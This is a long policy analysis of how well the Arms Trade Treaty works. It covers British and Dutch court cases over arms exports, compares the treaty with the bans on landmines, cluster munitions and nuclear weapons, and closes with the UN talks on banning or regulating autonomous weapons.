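The loss of detail is more worrying. Marksteiner said that almost half of the reports for 2015 met the Monitor's standard. If that share was also calculated from the reports due, slightly fewer than 30 states met the standard then, compared with 26 for 2024. The number of informative reports has hardly changed, while the number of parties that owe one has nearly doubled. Control Arms' *Twelfth Conference of States Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026), a statement to the parties, noted some improvements in the latest reports, with more governments than in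 the previous year distinguishing licences from deliveries and separating their figures by type of weapon.

More than half of the parties' initial reports, which describe their laws and control systems, are over nine years old, and the Monitor counted only seven governments that had updated theirs.

The treaty's clearest success is in reporting on small arms. *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the treaty with a significant increase in the number of states that report these transfers each year. Eight more African states have reported them since the treaty entered into force. The treaty is a plausible cause because it requires states to report, while reporting to the older UN Register of Conventional Arms is voluntary.

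But a government can report fully and still sell arms to an abusive army. The reports cover exports and imports but not refused applications, so they don't show how many sales the treaty prevented. They also miss much of the trade. In the public reports for 2024, the Monitor counted about 500,000 exported items of major conventional arms but only 30,000 imported ones, largely because many of the biggest importers are not parties to the treaty. *Transparency and reporting, and use of information* (2026), from the British conference centre Wilton Park, warns that late, missing and private reports make it harder to understand how states behave in the arms trade.

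### Did joining change what states sold?

No published statistical study appears to credibly isolate the treaty's effect on exports, either by comparing parties with non-parties or by comparing exports before and after ratification. The parties have done little to assess that effect themselves. Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty at 10* criticises a lack of attention during the treaty's first decade to its impact on actual transfers. In a separate Stimson commentary, a participant in the preparations for the tenth annual conference recalled "minimal discussion of actual arms transfers".

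A study would need to compare how exports changed in both groups of states. Suppose that governments that later joined the treaty had sent 20 per cent of their arms exports to armies committing serious abuses, and that this share fell to 15 per cent after they joined. Over the same years, the share for non-parties fell from 20 to 17 per cent. The estimated effect of joining would be:

(15 − 20) − (17 − 20) = −2 percentage points

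The estimate is smaller than the five-point fall among the parties because other states' exports to abusive armies fell too. It also assumes that, without the treaty, exports from the two groups would have changed in the same way. This is doubtful because states with good human rights records were more likely to ratify. In a simple comparison, restraint that these governments already practised would look like an effect of the treaty.

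Timing also makes the treaty's effect hard to isolate. EU members already had binding criteria when they ratified, so German or Italian exports would change little at that point even if risk assessment worked well. Russia's invasions of Ukraine then changed the demand for arms and the reasons for supplying them. Exporters outside the EU that joined later, such as South Korea, Brazil, Canada and China, would offer a cleaner test, but there are too few of them for a statistical estimate to be very reliable.

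The amount of conflict in the world is an even poorer measure of the treaty's effect. Andrea Edoardo Varisco, who leads the Monitor, compared the treaty's aims with figures from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which recorded 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since 1946. Those figures are a reason to license exports carefully, but they can't show whether the wars would have been worse without the treaty.

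China's record has drawn the harshest criticism. *How Progressives Enable China’s Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Bromund and Mosley, 2023) argues that Beijing joined to win applause and never meant to change its behaviour. The Heritage Foundation, which opposed American membership, published the report. It cites arms exports that China made after joining. These exports are good evidence that membership did not stop questionable Chinese sales, but they don't show whether China turned down other sales, since refusals rarely become public.

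Canada's record is more mixed. Before it joined in 2019, its parliament wrote the treaty's export criteria into law and required the foreign minister to refuse any permit that carried a "substantial risk" of the listed harms. This wording is stricter than the treaty's "overriding risk". In April 2020, seven months after the law took effect, Canada ended a freeze on new permits for Saudi Arabia that it had imposed before joining. A year later it cancelled permits for drone sensors sold to Turkey, after finding that the sensors had been used in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

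Studies of national law have the same limit. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) examined how parties put Articles 6 and 7 into their laws, policies and practice. It found that exporting parties used similar or nearly identical criteria to assess the risk of serious violations of human rights law or the laws of war, but treated the effect on peace and security very differently. GCSP deliberately did not examine states' transfer decisions.

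Álvarez Martínez, a researcher at the University of Manchester, is more pessimistic in a commentary that Udayavani republished. He argues that exports follow demand unless a sale would be very damaging politically, and that governments generally approve exports despite legal concerns. The court cases over Yemen and Gaza support part of his argument, and they give far more detail than any treaty report about how officials reached their decisions.

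### British judges and the war in Yemen

Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen in March 2015 as the leader of a coalition, and some of its aircraft and bombs were British. Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) asked the High Court in London to rule that Britain was breaking its own licensing rules by continuing to supply Saudi Arabia with them.

Those rules required ministers to refuse a licence if there was a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the arms in a serious violation of the laws of war. The wording came from the EU's common rules, which Britain applied through guidance under its Export Control Act of 2002. English courts do not directly enforce a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law, so the case depended on the "clear risk" test rather than directly on the Arms Trade Treaty.

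In July 2017 the High Court dismissed the claim. UN experts and NGOs had documented many apparently unlawful air strikes, but the judges accepted that the government had better information, some of which they heard in closed session. The government knew more about Saudi targeting procedures and could speak to Saudi commanders.

The Court of Appeal overturned this decision on 20 June 2019 on the single ground that the government had not tried to determine whether the coalition had broken the laws of war in past strikes. The judges thought the government could not rationally estimate the risk of future violations without addressing that question. They also noted that officials seemed to have decided by early 2016 to stop making such findings. The ruling required ministers to retake the decisions properly, but did not cancel existing licences or forbid new ones. The government promised that,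 in the meantime, it would not grant new licences for arms that might be used in Yemen.

In July 2020, the trade secretary, Liz Truss, announced the result of the new assessment. In it, the government treated credible allegations as if they were violations and concluded that they were "isolated incidents" that formed no pattern. It then resumed licensing. CAAT challenged this conclusion too, but the High Court rejected the claim in June 2023, again after hearing some of the evidence in secret.

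CAAT's victory in 2019 halted new licences for about a year and forced the government to examine evidence it had avoided, but it did not change the final decision. The judges reviewed how ministers had reasoned, and once the reasoning was adequate, they left the judgment about risk to the government.

### Fighter parts for Israel

The F-35 is an American-designed fighter that several countries build together. Companies in Britain and the Netherlands supply parts to a shared pool that Israel and other countries use to maintain their aircraft. The war in Gaza led to court cases in both countries over essentially the same trade.

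The British case was unusual because the government admitted the risk. In September 2024 it concluded that there was a clear risk that Israel might use British arms in serious violations of the laws of war, and suspended about 30 of some 350 licences. It exempted F-35 parts that did not go directly to Israel. Ministers departed from their own licensing criteria to do this, arguing that they could not cut Israel off from the pool of parts without disrupting the whole F-35 programme, which would harm international peace and security. The Canary's *UK arms exports soar to a record £9.2bn as transparency declines* (2026) quotes a report that describes this decision as proof of an export control system "broken beyond repair".

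Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, argued in court that the exception breached the Arms Trade Treaty, the Genocide Convention and the Geneva Conventions. The High Court dismissed the claim on 30 June 2025. It held that the decision whether to leave a multinational defence programme belonged to ministers, who answer to Parliament and voters. It declined to rule on whether Britain was breaching treaties that Parliament had not made part of domestic law. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November 2025.

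Dutch judges went much further for a time. The Netherlands hosts a regional store of American-owned F-35 parts and had allowed their export since 2016 under a general licence with no end date. Oxfam Novib, the Dutch branch of Oxfam, and two other groups asked the courts to stop deliveries to Israel. A district court refused in December 2023 because it thought the government had wide discretion in foreign policy.

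On 12 February 2024 the appeal court in The Hague ordered the state to stop exporting the parts to Israel within seven days. The court found a clear risk that Israel would use them in serious violations of the laws of war. It used the EU rules and the Arms Trade Treaty to interpret the Dutch regulations, and held that a minister who learns of such a risk cannot simply rely on an old licence. This went further than Article 7 of the treaty, which only encourages a government to reassess a licence in these circumstances. The order did not cover parts that the Netherlands sent to other countries in the programme, and in July 2024 a district court declined to extend it to them.

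On 3 October 2025, the Dutch Supreme Court changed the basis of the ruling. It held that the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself, since that was the minister's task. But it gave the minister six weeks to reassess the old licence and kept the ban on deliveries to Israel in place meanwhile. Varisco reported in August 2026 that the Netherlands had halted direct exports of the parts to Israel and that Dutch litigation was continuing.

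The two governments ended up with fairly similar policies. Neither sends F-35 parts directly to Israel, and both still supply other members of the programme. Britain adopted its policy by ministerial decision before the High Court ruled, while the Netherlands stopped direct deliveries because a court ordered it to.

The treaty mattered most in the Dutch appeal ruling, but even there the "clear risk" test came from the EU rules, and the Dutch groups would quite possibly have won their order without the treaty. It was not decisive in either British case. Even a direct ruling on the treaty might not have helped Al-Haq, because ministers justified the F-35 exception by citing the danger to peace and security, which resembles the balancing that one reading of Article 7 allows.

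### The argument that the treaty legitimises the trade

Anna Stavrianakis, the critical scholar of the arms trade, has argued since her article *Legitimising liberal militarism* (2016) that the treaty does more to justify arms exports by liberal states than to restrain them. Step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The treaty accepts the arms trade as lawful and lets each exporter assess the risk of its own sales.
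2. The tests are flexible enough for a government that wants to sell to find a way to approve the sale.
3. Such governments use this flexibility for important customers, partly by avoiding firm conclusions about evidence of abuse.
4. They then cite the procedure as proof that their exports are responsible, and treat the illicit trade and less scrupulous suppliers as the real problem.
5. This makes it easier for them to continue sales that public opposition might otherwise have stopped.
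6. Therefore the treaty helps to legitimise the trade that it claims to control.

The treaty's text supports the first premise. Defenders of the treaty can accept it too, because a regulatory treaty is meant to leave the activity it regulates lawful.

Britain's F-35 decision supports the view that the treaty has mainly given arms exports legal cover, though in an unexpected way. The government admitted the risk instead of manipulating its estimate, and set the criteria aside for a reason that the court would not question. Openly setting rules aside under pressure may still be better than evading them in secret, because critics can see what happened, but the sale goes ahead either way.

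The Yemen case is strong evidence for the third premise as it applies to Britain. The Court of Appeal found that officials had not reached the conclusions that would have made the sales hard to defend. Stavrianakis calls this kind of avoidance the production of "non-knowledge". The case is weaker evidence about exporters in general, because other governments with similar rules did restrict arms sales to Saudi Arabia.

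The fourth premise is easy to confirm. British ministers answered criticism of the Saudi sales by saying that Britain had one of the strictest export control systems in the world. The EU made a milder version of this argument at the treaty's conference in August 2026 by citing its binding criteria. According to The Brussels Times, the same statement put the value of the licences that EU members issued in 2024 at almost €316 billion. This total shows that governments can emphasise control while licensing exports on a very large scale. It does not prove that any particular sale was wrong, and much of the recent trade has been for European defence and Ukraine.

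The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which has the least evidence and is a claim about what would have happened without the treaty. Britain sold combat aircraft to Saudi Arabia in the 1980s, long before the treaty existed, and has used published licensing criteria since 2000. Ministers could have presented the Yemen sales as carefully assessed even if the treaty negotiations had failed. The United States has kept supplying Israel without being a party to the treaty, so a large exporter evidently does not need it to justify controversial sales.

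The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Stavrianakis's. Risk assessment gives exporters a respectable way to defend sales they want to make, and the treaty has spread that practice and given it international approval. Nobody knows whether any sale went ahead because of this. Defenders of the treaty have the same problem, because they also need to show what would have happened without it.

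### Three replies

Defenders answer that the treaty helps opponents of arms sales challenge them. Impakter's *UN Arms Trade Treaty's Difficult First Decade* concludes that the treaty has "strengthened and legitimised" campaigning against human rights violations. Varisco said at the Monitor's launch that the treaty's standards create openings for court cases over export decisions. This reply is partly right. The court cases did more than give governments legal cover, because they exposed evidence and reasoning that governments would not otherwise have published. But the campaigners' two main victories rested largely on the EU's "clear risk" test, which is older than the treaty. Exporters outside the EU often have no such test, so the treaty could matter more there if courts are willing to hear challenges.

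Another reply concerns countries that had no controls. Where arms used to pass through a state's ports without a licence, a new licensing law gives officials the power to stop them. Legitimation is a poor description of this change, because there was no existing system to legitimise. SIPRI's review *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Varisco, Maletta and Robin, 2021) records that states committed to joining received help to build their capacity. The rise in small-arms reporting from Africa suggests that some governments now at least record what crosses their borders. How well they enforce the new laws is less certain. This reply also does little to answer Stavrianakis's main complaint, which is about wealthy exporters that already had control systems.

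The last reply is that some states have refused or suspended exports. According to the Monitor, during the war in Gaza Spain approved an arms embargo on Israel, Slovenia banned the arms trade with it, Canada suspended new export authorisations and Belgium prohibited the transit of military equipment to it. These decisions show that exporters can turn down sales for humanitarian reasons. Álvarez Martínez's account of demand gives this too little weight, although he allows for cases that would be very damaging politically. Varisco said that such measures fit the treaty's purpose but were "not always primarily or explicitly motivated by the ATT". Switzerland, for example, stopped authorising exports of war material to countries fighting Iran, including the United States, because of its neutrality.

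These measures also tend to come late. Laura Boillot of Article 36, a British group that works on the harm weapons cause, said at the launch that too many governments restrict exports only after civilians have died, even though the effects of heavy bombs in cities were already known. She cited the American decision in May 2024 to pause a shipment of about 3,500 bombs to Israel over fears for civilians in the crowded city of Rafah. Only the hold on the 2,000-pound bombs continued, and Washington later reversed it. The United States had never been a party to the treaty and had disowned its signature almost five years earlier, yet its officials connected the type of weapon, its likely use and the danger to civilians, as Article 7 requires parties to do.

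## Have the treaties that ban weapons achieved more?

Parties to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions have destroyed more than 55 million mines and 1.49 million cluster munitions. The Arms Trade Treaty has produced no comparable result, and neither has the nuclear ban, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Measured by countable results, two of the three bans have achieved more than the Arms Trade Treaty, but they covered weapons that most governments could do without.

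### Four treaties on the same measures

Most of the figures on mines and cluster munitions come from two annual surveys, the Landmine Monitor and the Cluster Munition Monitor. The campaigns behind the two bans publish these surveys, much as Control Arms publishes the ATT Monitor. Human Rights Watch contributed to the latest editions and summarises them in *Landmines* (2026) and *Cluster Munitions* (2026).

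| Measure | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Nuclear ban | Arms Trade Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign launch to adoption | 1992 to 1997, 5 years | 2003 to 2008, 5 years | 2007 to 2017, 10 years | 2003 to 2013, 9½ years |
| Parties in 2026 | 162 | 112 | 75 | 118 |
| Leading producers | United States, Russia, China and India outside | Britain, France and Germany inside; United States, Russia and China outside | All nine nuclear-armed states outside | Seven of the ten largest exporters inside; United States, Russia and Israel outside |
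| Compliance checks | Annual reports, requests for explanation, campaign-run monitor | Annual reports, requests for explanation, campaign-run monitor | Safeguards on civilian nuclear material; no working system to verify disarmament | Annual reports, campaign-run monitor |
| Withdrawals | Five | One | None | None, but the United States disowned its signature |
| Measurable results | Over 55 million mines destroyed; 32 parties cleared of known mines | 1.49 million munitions destroyed; 11 parties cleared | No warheads destroyed | More states report small-arms transfers; no measured fall in harmful exports |

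The bans on mines and cluster munitions took about half as long as the Arms Trade Treaty, mainly because willing states left the forum where one country could block them. The starting dates for this comparison are a little arbitrary. In *Changing History?*, the political scientist Jennifer Erickson notes that NGOs began to organise widely against cluster munitions in 1999–2000, before they formed a coalition. The idea of an arms trade treaty also predates Control Arms.

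The bans' formal checks are hardly stronger than the Arms Trade Treaty's. Only about half of the parties to the cluster munitions ban regularly file the required annual report, and five have never filed one, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). The Arms Trade Treaty's reporting record is no worse. But a ban depends less on what governments report, because any use of the weapon by a party is a breach. Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party since states adopted the convention in May 2008.

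### Stockpiles, producers and casualties

The Mine Ban Treaty has 162 parties, and 157 of them report that they have no stockpiled mines. Human Rights Watch counts 94 countries that have finished destroying theirs. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks in breach of the treaty. Clearing mined land takes much longer than destroying stockpiles, and Croatia finished clearing its land only in March 2026.

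All 42 parties that declared stockpiles of cluster munitions have destroyed them, including 179 million bomblets. Six parties keep a few live ones for research and training, and Germany keeps the most, with 50.

Some of these countries had used the weapon on a large scale. The United States, France and Britain dropped 61,000 cluster bombs on Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, and American and British forces used nearly 13,000 more in Iraq in 2003, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). Britain and France later joined the ban, giving up a weapon they had recently used in war.

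The Convention on Cluster Munitions can be compared most closely with the Arms Trade Treaty on transfers, which both treaties cover. At least 15 countries once supplied more than 50 types of cluster munition to at least 60 others. Since the convention entered into force in 2010, no party is known to have supplied any for a purpose it doesn't allow, according to Handicap International. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty still sell every category of weapon it covers, and may lawfully do so.

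A planned delivery could soon test the cluster ban's record. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress that private companies from Türkiye, the United States and Bulgaria, which is a party to the convention, would move almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine.

Erickson cites a count of at least 34 countries that once made cluster munitions. UN News (2025) reported that 18 had stopped, and that all but Argentina were parties to the treaty that bans them. Another 18 countries, none of them parties, still produce the weapons or reserve the right to do so. The Monitor found evidence of new production in nine of these, including China, India, Russia and South Korea. It also lists 15 actual or potential producers of antipersonnel mines, of which India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea appear to be active.

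Casualties have still risen since 2022. The Insider, a Russian news site, gives the Landmine Monitor's totals as 7,093 people killed or injured in 2020, about 5,500 in 2021 and about 4,700 in 2022. The total then rose to 6,929 in 2025. Common Dreams' *'Truly Barbaric'* (2025) puts all recorded casualties from 1999 to 2024 at 165,724, or roughly 6,400 a year. The 2025 total was somewhat higher than this average, which covers the years since the Mine Ban Treaty entered into force.

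But these totals are a poor measure of the treaty's effect. They include casualties from other unexploded weapons, such as shells. Improvised mines killed or injured 1,530 people in 2025, more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). Armed groups lay many of these mines, and the treaty binds only states. Half of all the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that both Myanmar's army and the militias fighting it use mines widely.

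The same pattern is sharper for cluster munitions. Casualties rose from 314 in 2024 to 1,063 in 2025, according to Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* (2026). The highest total on record is 1,172, in 2022, according to Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. Ukraine accounted for 927 of the 2025 casualties, and neither Ukraine nor Russia belongs to the convention.

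So most of the recent harm has occurred where the bans do not apply. This would be expected if the bans restrained their members, but also if governments joined only when they did not expect to need the weapon.

### How stigma is supposed to restrain outsiders

Supporters of bans claim that the treaties also influence states that refuse to join, by attaching a stigma to the banned weapon. Once most countries have outlawed a weapon, a government that uses it has to defend its choice of weapon as well as the attack. Allies that belong to the treaty may object or refuse to let the weapon cross their territory. Manufacturers lose customers, and officers learn to plan without the weapon.

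A regulatory treaty can do less than a ban to stigmatize a weapon. It may embarrass a government over one sale of rifles to an abusive army, but rifles themselves remain acceptable.

Erickson, whose figures run to 2017, found that many states outside the Mine Ban Treaty had generally complied with it. She also thought that the ban on cluster munitions had increased the stigma on non-parties that used them. Twenty-five non-parties voted for the annual UN resolution backing the cluster munitions convention in December 2025. But voting for a resolution requires little of a state, and stigma matters most when a non-party has a military reason to use the weapon.

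American landmine policy gives the idea some support. The United States refused to join the Mine Ban Treaty without exceptions for its security needs, but in 2014 Barack Obama limited American use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean peninsula. Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020 and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. No treaty required Obama or Biden to set this limit, so disapproval of the weapon is plausibly part of the reason they did.

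The restraint ended during the war in Ukraine. Biden's administration delivered antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in November and December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), although Ukraine, as a party to the treaty, had promised never to acquire any. Mine survivors protested at a treaty conference in Cambodia around the same time. In 2025 the second Trump administration reversed the earlier limits on American use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The same article describes visual evidence that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, in Iran in March 2026.

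The United States acted even more openly with cluster munitions. It announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. The first came more than 16 months after Russia's full-scale invasion. Disapproval of the weapon may have contributed to that delay, but it evidently did not prevent the later deliveries.

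Since then the United States has moved further from the ban. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the US defence department, five years after announcing that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) also cites evidence that the United States intends to resume its own production. In December 2025 the United States voted against the UN resolution for the first time, joined only by Russia. Russia defends cluster munitions as lawful weapons and blames the harm on improper use.

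Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for stigma. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021. In March 2025 its parties condemned nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, while European members of NATO were discussing whether to accept French nuclear protection (MeteoWeb, *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi*, 2025). The UN Secretary-General said in April 2026 that the number of warheads was rising for the first time in decades (RTTNews, *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns*, 2026). No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that restraint began decades before the treaty.

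The treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, with five days to agree on an action plan for the next five years. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals had expired in February. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that delegates stressed the need for a way to verify disarmament. None of the parties has nuclear weapons, so there would be little to inspect at present.

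This evidence suggests that stigma does political damage, but governments have accepted the damage when they wanted the weapon enough. Stigma may still prevent use in less urgent cases, though this would be hard to detect. When Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty, the president of the treaty's parties said in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon joins global anti landmine treaty* that the stigma "endures and continues to grow". That is hard to accept, because five states had just left the treaty.

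### Why five states left the Mine Ban Treaty

Five states have left the Mine Ban Treaty, the first to do so since it entered into force in 1999. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Notice takes effect after six months, so all five had left by February 2026. All cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes the five exits as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

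Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers. That is more than a quarter of the number that parties to the treaty have destroyed since 1999, enough to offset part of the treaty's main achievement. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies. Finland plans to start making a million mines in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

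Ukraine could not do the same, because a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the conflict ends. In July 2025 it announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during the war. The treaty does not allow this, and several parties have objected formally. Ukraine has since produced and used mines, including some made by 3D printing and some dropped by drones.

Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so.

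The dispute over these exits is partly about whether mines are still useful in war. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, doubts that they are much use in a war dominated by drones and says the money would be better spent on advanced equipment. The governments that left evidently disagree. If she is right, they have endangered their own civilians for very little military benefit, but Ukraine's decision to use mines despite the legal and diplomatic consequences suggests that an army under attack still finds them useful.

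Other governments did not quickly follow. At least 22 parties expressed deep concern about the withdrawals, and Lebanon joined the treaty during a conflict of its own.

No party has left the Arms Trade Treaty, but this is weak evidence that its members are more committed than those of the landmine ban. A government that decides it needs landmines has to break the ban or leave it. One that wants to make a controversial arms sale can usually remain in good standing under the Arms Trade Treaty by finding that the risk is not "overriding". The ban's rigidity makes it more fragile in a crisis, but it also forces a government to change course in public. Poland gave six months' notice that it was leaving, so other countries had time to argue against the decision.

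### Campaigners chose weapons that states could spare

The stockpile figures do not show that a ban on arms exports would have worked better than the Arms Trade Treaty. Campaigners sought bans where they thought governments would accept them, so the type of weapon influenced both the choice of treaty and how well it worked.

Landmines were a favourable case for a ban. Erickson recounts that campaigners recruited retired military leaders to argue that antipersonnel mines were unreliable and had little strategic value. Mines were also cheap, and their manufacturers expected to earn more from clearing them than from selling them, which removed a source of opposition. During the 1990s, campaigners left cluster munitions out of their demands because they feared that some supportive governments would withdraw.

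Small arms were the next target and a much harder one, because armies and police forces depend on them and the market is more profitable. According to Erickson, NGOs largely accepted regulation as the goal because they thought it was the only kind of agreement they could get.

Technology also made a difference. The cluster convention's definition of the banned weapon excludes some newer munitions with electronic self-destruct mechanisms and more accurate targeting, so countries that could afford these lost less by joining. Erickson argues that exporters had no such substitute for selling arms, so the sceptical ones weakened the Arms Trade Treaty's text instead.

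This is part of her broader account of what the treaties changed. Sweden and six other states had already proposed a ban on cluster munitions in 1974, but they had only 13 supporters by 1976 and gave up. During the Cold War, the superpowers set the arms control agenda and cared mainly about the risk of nuclear war. When it ended, it was unclear who would lead and what the main threat would be, and small states and NGOs used the opportunity to pursue bans. They based their case on harm to civilians and, for landmines, negotiated without the states that wanted to block a ban.

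Large military states remained powerful, and Erickson finds that their power limited each later agreement more than the last. She also finds that the Arms Trade Treaty, with its consensus rule and its concessions to Washington, looks more like traditional arms control than either ban does. She argues that a strong text was possible only where powerful states could adapt to it or did not care enough to stop it, which gives treaty design a smaller role than campaigners usually give it.

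The nuclear ban fits this explanation. Its supporters applied the landmine model to a weapon that its owners consider essential, and Erickson doubted that the same strategies would have similar effects. So far the ban has produced no measurable results, whereas the two bans on weapons that many states could spare produced large ones. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and the nuclear treaty is still young, but they suggest that a treaty's results depend more on the weapon than on the treaty's form.

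The treaties also govern different acts, which makes their results hard to compare. Observers can count weapons destroyed under a ban, such as the 55 million destroyed mines, but the Arms Trade Treaty would succeed by preventing sales. Even if it had prevented thousands of harmful exports, there would be no comparable count.

Landmines partly avoid these problems, because states have tried both regulating and banning them. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons left antipersonnel mines lawful but restricted how armies could use them, and its parties tightened the rules in 1996. The United States, Russia, China and India accept the tighter rules but remain outside the ban. Regulation thus covered the major military powers but let them keep the weapon, and Erickson notes that critics considered the original convention ineffective and full of loopholes. The ban covered fewer of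 those powers but obtained far more from the states that joined. The comparison is still imperfect, because the governments most willing to give up mines chose the ban.

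## What have the talks on autonomous weapons shown about combining a ban with regulation?

States restricted landmines in one treaty and banned them in another. For autonomous weapons, campaigners and many governments want a single instrument that would ban some and regulate the rest, an arrangement known as the two-tier approach. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the United Nations for negotiations on rules for these weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against, and a conference in Geneva three weeks later left open whether any new rules would be binding.

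### From a complete ban to two tiers

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone activates the weapon, which then relies on its sensors and a preset target description. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot picks each target by remote control is not autonomous. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI, though AI can make its behaviour harder to predict or explain.

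Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has called for binding rules since 2013, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. At first it wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons altogether. In about 2018 Mary Wareham, speaking for the campaign, told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, that states might look elsewhere for a treaty "to prohibit fully autonomous weapons". The campaigner Verity Coyle told Fortune (2021) that "60-odd countries" favoured a ban. By January 2024 the demand had changed, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) urged governments to negotiate a treaty that would both ban and regulate these weapons.

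The narrower demand is more practical because navies already use defences that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and few governments with such systems would give them up. A two-tier treaty can keep these defences legal while banning weapons that target people.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control, and any designed or used to attack people directly. For the rest, it has proposed since 2021 that states restrict the types of target, the area, duration and scale of an attack, and use near civilians. It would also require a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. Under these rules an army could not release a drone to attack anyone carrying a rifle, but it might be allowed to send one to search a stretch of open sea for enemy warships for an hour.

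Stop Killer Robots now takes nearly the same position. It wants to ban systems that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. The proposed ban on weapons that target people would apply no matter how careful the user was, whereas the Arms Trade Treaty's prohibitions depend on the circumstances of a sale.

### What the expert group agreed, and what it cut

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. An expert group then worked on the elements of a possible instrument. Its March 2026 draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026).

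The group finished in the early hours of 5 September. Its final text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version no longer mentions:

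- the design and development of the weapons;
- international law other than the laws of war;
- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), American and Russian delegates also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. It reports that the two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft.

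Most of these cuts weakened the regulation. Requiring that a weapon be reliable, that investigators be able to trace what it did, or that a human check each strike beforehand would leave the weapon lawful. The military powers therefore objected to strict regulation as well as to a ban.

The ban had also become very narrow. A weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is already unlawful to use, so banning it adds little beyond clarity. A ban on weapons that target people would be new, but Stop Killer Robots complained in August, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), that states had not addressed it in the expert group at all.

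### Where the military powers stand

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and the votes since then show roughly how the main military powers' positions have changed. The 2026 vote was in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, while the earlier votes were in the full Assembly.

| State | December 2023 | December 2024 | October 2026 |
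|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Did not oppose or abstain | Did not oppose or abstain | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Against | Abstained | Did not oppose |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against |

Russia maintains that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and needs no adaptation. Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, repeated this in Geneva in November, according to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026). Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the newspaper that Moscow also feared rules for "killer robots" would cover highly automated systems already in service. He warned against repeating the Arms Trade Treaty, which he said states had adopted hastily in 2013 and which changed little in practice. The treaty followed more than six years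 of UN work, so "hastily" seems wrong. His doubt about its practical effect is better founded, but it could equally support stronger wording.

The United States wants non-binding guidelines on autonomous weapons and in early October proposed taking five years to write them. It prefers to apply existing law through testing, legal reviews of new weapons and procedures for their use. Israel argues that whether a system is lawful depends on the conditions of use and the kind of human involvement, as well as on its autonomy. Both governments say the technology could make attacks more accurate.

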